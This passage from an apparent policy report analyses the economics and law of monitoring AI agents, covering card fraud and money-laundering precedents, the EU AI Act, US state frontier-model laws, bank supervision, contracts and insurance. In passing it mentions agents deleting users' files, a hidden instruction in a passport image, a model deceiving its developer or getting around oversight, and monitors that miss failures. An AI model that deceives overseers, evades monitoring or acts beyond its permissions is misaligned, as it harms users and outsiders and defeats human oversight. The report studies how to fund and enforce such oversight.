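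| Accuracy | UK industry stops 69% of attempted fraud by value | 4% of alerts lead to a report; share of criminal money caught unknown | 30% of appealed decisions reversed; missed harm unknown | Many false alarms; missed attacks unknown |
| Under cost pressure | US banks cut rewards but spent more on fraud prevention | TD Bank left 92% of transaction volume unmonitored | TikTok cut moderators by 41% | Nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated |

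Card fraud monitoring has the best record, and it is the only one of the four where the company paying for monitoring both bears a large share of the losses and soon learns what it missed. Cardholders read their statements and dispute purchases they didn't make, so a bank can compare each month's losses with what it spent on monitoring. Refund rules make it hard for banks to pass the whole loss on to customers.

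Security teams have a strong motive to monitor but get little feedback on how well their monitoring works. If a company goes a year without finding an intruder, its monitoring may be excellent, or it may have missed one. This makes it hard to justify hiring another analyst, even when the company itself would bear much of the loss from a breach.

Anti-money-laundering work has the strongest legal duty of the four. The law made banks spend heavily, but there is no good measure of how much crime that spending prevents. Without one, a bank can satisfy the duty with paperwork, or neglect it for years as TD Bank did. Content moderation has a partial legal duty, and the result outsiders can check best is wrongful removal, which isn't the main harm.

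Four industries are too few to separate these conditions statistically, and TD Bank is an extreme case that became public because prosecutors pursued it. The contrast within banking is still useful because it involves the same kind of firm, with similar data and staff. Banks may lose money when they miss card fraud, and they check card payments as they happen. Missing a money launderer cost at least one large bank nothing until prosecutors pursued it, and that bank had left most of its transactions out of its laundering checks.

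### How monitoring AI differs

Every card payment has the same few fields, and the bank only has to decide whether the cardholder authorised it. An AI agent can do almost anything its tools allow, and whether an action was acceptable may depend on what a user meant by "clean up". A monitor for agents therefore has to handle many more kinds of harm, with fewer examples of each to learn from.

Large US debit issuers have far more examples to work from than Anthropic, which had 52 real cases when it measured auto mode's miss rate. At a fraud rate of 0.108%, the issuers see about 69 million fraudulent purchases a year, and they eventually identify most of them.

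Feedback on an agent's mistakes also depends on whom they hurt. If an agent deletes its user's files, the user will soon notice and complain, as a cardholder does about a fraudulent charge. But if a bank's agent wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may never find out that it made a mistake. Card fraud is therefore a fair precedent for harm to an agent's own users, while harm to outsiders is closer to money laundering.

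The incentives of whoever runs the monitor also matter. A bank that screens for card fraud is mostly looking for strangers trying to rob it, so it has no reason to be lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI have a conflict of interest because they sell coding agents together with the monitors that check them. A monitor that blocks too much makes the agent less useful, and one that reports every failure makes it look unreliable. A bank that checks its own customers for money laundering has a similar conflict, and prosecutors said TD Bank put "customer experience" ahead of its controls. Developers have more to lose than such a bank, though, because a customer may leave if an agent destroys its data. An independent monitoring firm would have less of a conflict, but it normally can't run probes inside a commercial model.

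False alarms are usually easier to handle when monitoring AI agents than when monitoring bank transactions. A wrongly refused card payment can lose the shop a sale, and a laundering alert needs a person to investigate it. When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent can usually try another way. Developers can therefore tolerate more false alarms than a bank can, as long as the agent rather than a person deals with them.

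## Laws, contracts and insurance that shift the bill

In theory, a firm monitors more for harm to outsiders if it has to pay for that harm. Laws, contracts and insurance can change how much it pays. But at the end of 2026, the EU's main monitoring duties haven't taken effect, US rules mostly require reports, and developers' standard contracts leave most losses with the deployer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

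The Act's monitoring duties cover "high-risk" systems, which are mostly defined by a list of uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and credit assessment. Many of these duties fall on the "provider", the firm that develops a system and sells it, or puts it to use, under its own name. The provider may not be the company that trained the model. A bank that builds its own agent on a rented model is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

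| Article | What the Act requires | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Provider |
| 14 | People can understand, overrule and stop the system | Provider, through the system's design |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider |
| 26 | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer |
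| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale | Provider |

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the logs to help people identify risks and substantial changes and to support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, the company's draft compliance notes, presents these fields as the minimum for high-risk systems in general, which is stricter than the law.

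A bank could therefore argue that it complies by logging times, tool calls and errors but none of the text. Those logs would leave out the hidden instruction in the passport image. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

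Articles 26 and 72 require firms to use their records as well as keep them, but they set no minimum coverage, maximum miss rate or deadline for detecting harm. Banks can meet Article 26's monitoring duty by following financial-services rules on internal governance. Article 14 mentions the tendency to trust a machine too much, but a firm might still try to comply by using approval prompts, which people mostly click through.

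### Exemptions and delays

Coding agents, the source of most published monitoring results, aren't on the Act's high-risk list. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A listed system can also be exempt from the duties if it does only a narrow procedural task and doesn't profile people. The duties would probably apply to the bank's agent if it judged applicants' creditworthiness, but not if it only checked passports.

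Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require deployers to keep traces.

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's regulator AKOS. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers credit assessment.

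Until then, a bank that keeps no traces of its credit agent breaks none of these rules. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives firms a reason to launch early. Once the duties begin, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models.

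### What compliance might cost

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system comply, or roughly 4% of the approximately €170,000 it assumed such a system costs. Checking that the system complied could add €3,000 to €7,500, and a deployer would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission's consultants had estimated how long each task takes and multiplied the time by a wage.

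The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the Act, argued in 2021 that the cost would be far higher, at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the official study replied that this figure treated all AI spending as high-risk, when they expected only about a tenth of systems to qualify. They also objected that it included the cost of a quality-management system for every firm, though many already have one. These are strong objections to the €31 billion total, but they don't show that the official per-system estimate is right.

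The oversight estimate of €8,000 a year looks much too low for agents. At €40 an hour, it pays for 200 hours a year, or about four hours a week, which is enough to review 24 cases at ten minutes each. Reviewers in the earlier cost example received 4,000 cases a day. The estimate may be reasonable for a small employer that uses software to sort job applications, but a large bank's agents could use up the year's review hours in one morning. Record-keeping could cost less than expected, since storage is cheap and many firms already keep traces to find faults.

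### State laws on frontier AI

Three US states have passed laws for developers of frontier models, which the laws define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A bank that only rents such a model has no duties under these laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
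| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law doesn't specify how much the developer must monitor. The state can penalise a developer that promises in its framework to read every internal trace and then doesn't, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising less.

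The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This could deter a company from inventing a coverage figure, but it would not push the company to publish one.

Few incidents qualify as critical. Three of the four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic's false police tip clearly doesn't qualify, and the break-ins during security tests probably don't either. The law probably wouldn't have required reports of the incidents from which the public learned most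 about monitoring in 2026.

The reporting deadlines could also discourage a developer from looking for incidents. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, and Illinois's 72 hours begin when it learns enough to believe that one has happened. A developer that never reads its traces may never trigger either deadline. An Illinois auditor could notice this. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audit must examine internal controls and compliance with the framework. The developer must hire the auditor and pay a share of the state agency's administrative costs.

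California limits penalties to $1 million per violation, and Illinois to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's limit depends on how much damage the incident did. In the earlier example, a firm that would lose $50 million from an incident spent $1.6 million a year on monitoring. Adding a $1 million penalty per incident would raise that spending by only about $20,000.

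Victims can't sue under the Illinois or New York laws, according to IRMI, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties under that state's law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that California's legislators dropped liability provisions after industry lobbying. Victims may still have claims under ordinary law.

The case for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows what to require. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that detailed rules can't keep up with the technology, while required transparency holds developers to their own safety commitments. This is a good reason not to require a particular monitor by law, but it applies less to requiring a coverage figure, which would mean the same thing whatever technology a developer used.

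California may go further. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the state government's November proposals for independent checks throughout development and deployment, wider incident reporting and power to order an emergency shutdown. So far these are only recommendations. California has already passed SB 813, which creates voluntary audits. A developer that had an audit can cite it in court, where it is relevant to liability but not decisive, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

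### Bank supervisors

In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models such as credit scores. The new guidance covers validation and monitoring but excludes generative and agentic AI because they change too quickly, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The bulletin also says supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following the guidance.

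The OCC partly filled this gap in November with a framework for bank examiners, though the framework sets no enforceable requirements. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, following a presidential order. It suggests that a bank match its controls to what could go wrong rather than to how advanced the model is. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

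Other laws still apply to what the agent does. If the agent breaks a lending or privacy law, the bank can't excuse itself by saying the guidance doesn't cover agents. These laws give the bank a reason to monitor, although the bank's risk is small if nobody is likely to detect the breach.

Bank examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank that knows an examiner will ask for its traces has some reason to keep them, but the strength of that reason depends on what the examiner can do about an unsatisfactory answer. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber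 Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticise banks.

### Signs of enforcement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, has made the most visible move. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

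The FTC's general power doesn't require a developer to monitor anything. It most clearly lets the agency punish a company that claims to monitor its agents and doesn't. The agency has also treated poor data security as unfair to consumers, and it could try the same argument against a developer whose careless monitoring let its agents harm people. The subpoenas show that the agency is using its power to investigate, but not that either company broke the law. They also give developers a reason to keep good records and to be careful about what they write down.

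It is harder to tell whether anyone is enforcing California's law. The state has a portal for incident reports, but the law keeps individual reports out of public records. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary alone won't reveal much about monitoring, because a summary with no incidents could mean that none occurred, that developers missed them or that the definition of an incident excluded them.

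### What developers' contracts say

Anthropic's standard 2025 commercial terms make customers responsible for deciding whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. OpenAI's 2025 business terms are similar. A deployer that lets an agent act alone is therefore usually responsible for supervising it, even if the developer screens some of the same traffic.

Both companies also limit most of their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a firm pays a developer $365,000 a year to run a thousand agent tasks a day, and a fault that breaches the contract costs the firm $5 million. The firm could recover at most $365,000, about 7% of its loss, and possibly less because the terms also exclude many indirect losses, such as lost profits.

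The developers promise to defend customers against some claims, mainly that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property. This promise, called an indemnity, wouldn't help a bank whose agent sent a credit file to a stranger. Customers in turn indemnify the developer against some claims arising from their own use.

This division makes some sense, because the bank chooses what its agent can access and sees what happens afterwards. But the developer is often better able to build a good monitor, and the cap leaves it with little to lose from any one customer. Large customers can negotiate higher caps or the right to see how well the developer's monitor works, while small firms mostly have to accept the standard terms.

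A contract can't take away the rights of people who didn't sign it. An EU directive from 2024 treats software as a product, so people can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving that the maker was careless. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume that its product was defective, which could make missing logs expensive. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, or discrimination or privacy breaches on their own, so it offers little to an applicant whom a bank's AI agent wrongly rejects.

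### Insurance

Some insurers are trying to avoid AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, produced optional clauses that they can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a broader clause for several other kinds of liability policy, excluding almost any use of AI. An exclusion gives the deployer a reason to monitor its AI, because the deployer then bears the loss, but a firm with few assets may take the risk without monitoring.

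Demand for cover is probably growing. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies leave significant gaps. The growth rate alone is a poor guide to the size of the losses, since there were very few such lawsuits in 2021.

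Specialist policies have started to fill the gaps. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. A firm needs records to prove such a claim, even if it has no other use for them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, links insurance for AI agents to certification under its own standard, which includes logging what they do. This nearly makes logging a condition of cover, though certification can't guarantee that anyone reads the logs.

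According to the website agentliability-eu.pages.dev, insurers treat logs as primary evidence, and firms without complete logs risk losing all or part of a claim. This is plausible, but policy wording or a case of an insurer refusing a claim for this reason would be better evidence.

### How large a discount would have to be

Suppose a firm pays $600,000 a year to insure its agents. Each year it has a 5% chance of an incident that would cost the insurer $8 million and the firm another $1 million in uninsured losses. Better monitoring would cost $300,000 a year and halve that chance.

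The monitoring would save the firm 2.5% of $1 million, or $25,000 a year on average. The firm would therefore need a discount of at least

$300,000 − $25,000 = $275,000,

or 46% of its premium, before it bought the monitoring. A 10% discount would change nothing.

The insurer would save 2.5% of $8 million, or $200,000 a year, so it can't afford a discount of $275,000. If each incident also does $5 million of damage to outsiders who can't recover their losses, monitoring would prevent an average of $125,000 of that damage a year, bringing its total benefit to $350,000. Monitoring would then be worth buying for society as a whole, but neither the firm nor the insurer would have a reason to pay for it.

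If the law made the firm pay for that damage and the policy covered it, the premium would rise, but the insurer's saving from monitoring would also rise, to $325,000. The insurer could then offer the $275,000 discount and still keep $50,000 of the saving. It would also have to check that the firm kept the monitor running, and if those checks cost more than $50,000 a year, the insurer would lose money by offering the discount.

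Insurers can get firms to monitor their agents by making monitoring a condition of cover, even when a discount would not persuade them. If an insurer refuses to insure an unmonitored agent, and the firm needs insurance to win a contract worth $1 million a year in profit, the firm will pay $300,000 for the monitoring. It does so because the customer insists on insurance, and it loses that reason if another insurer offers the same cover without requiring monitoring.
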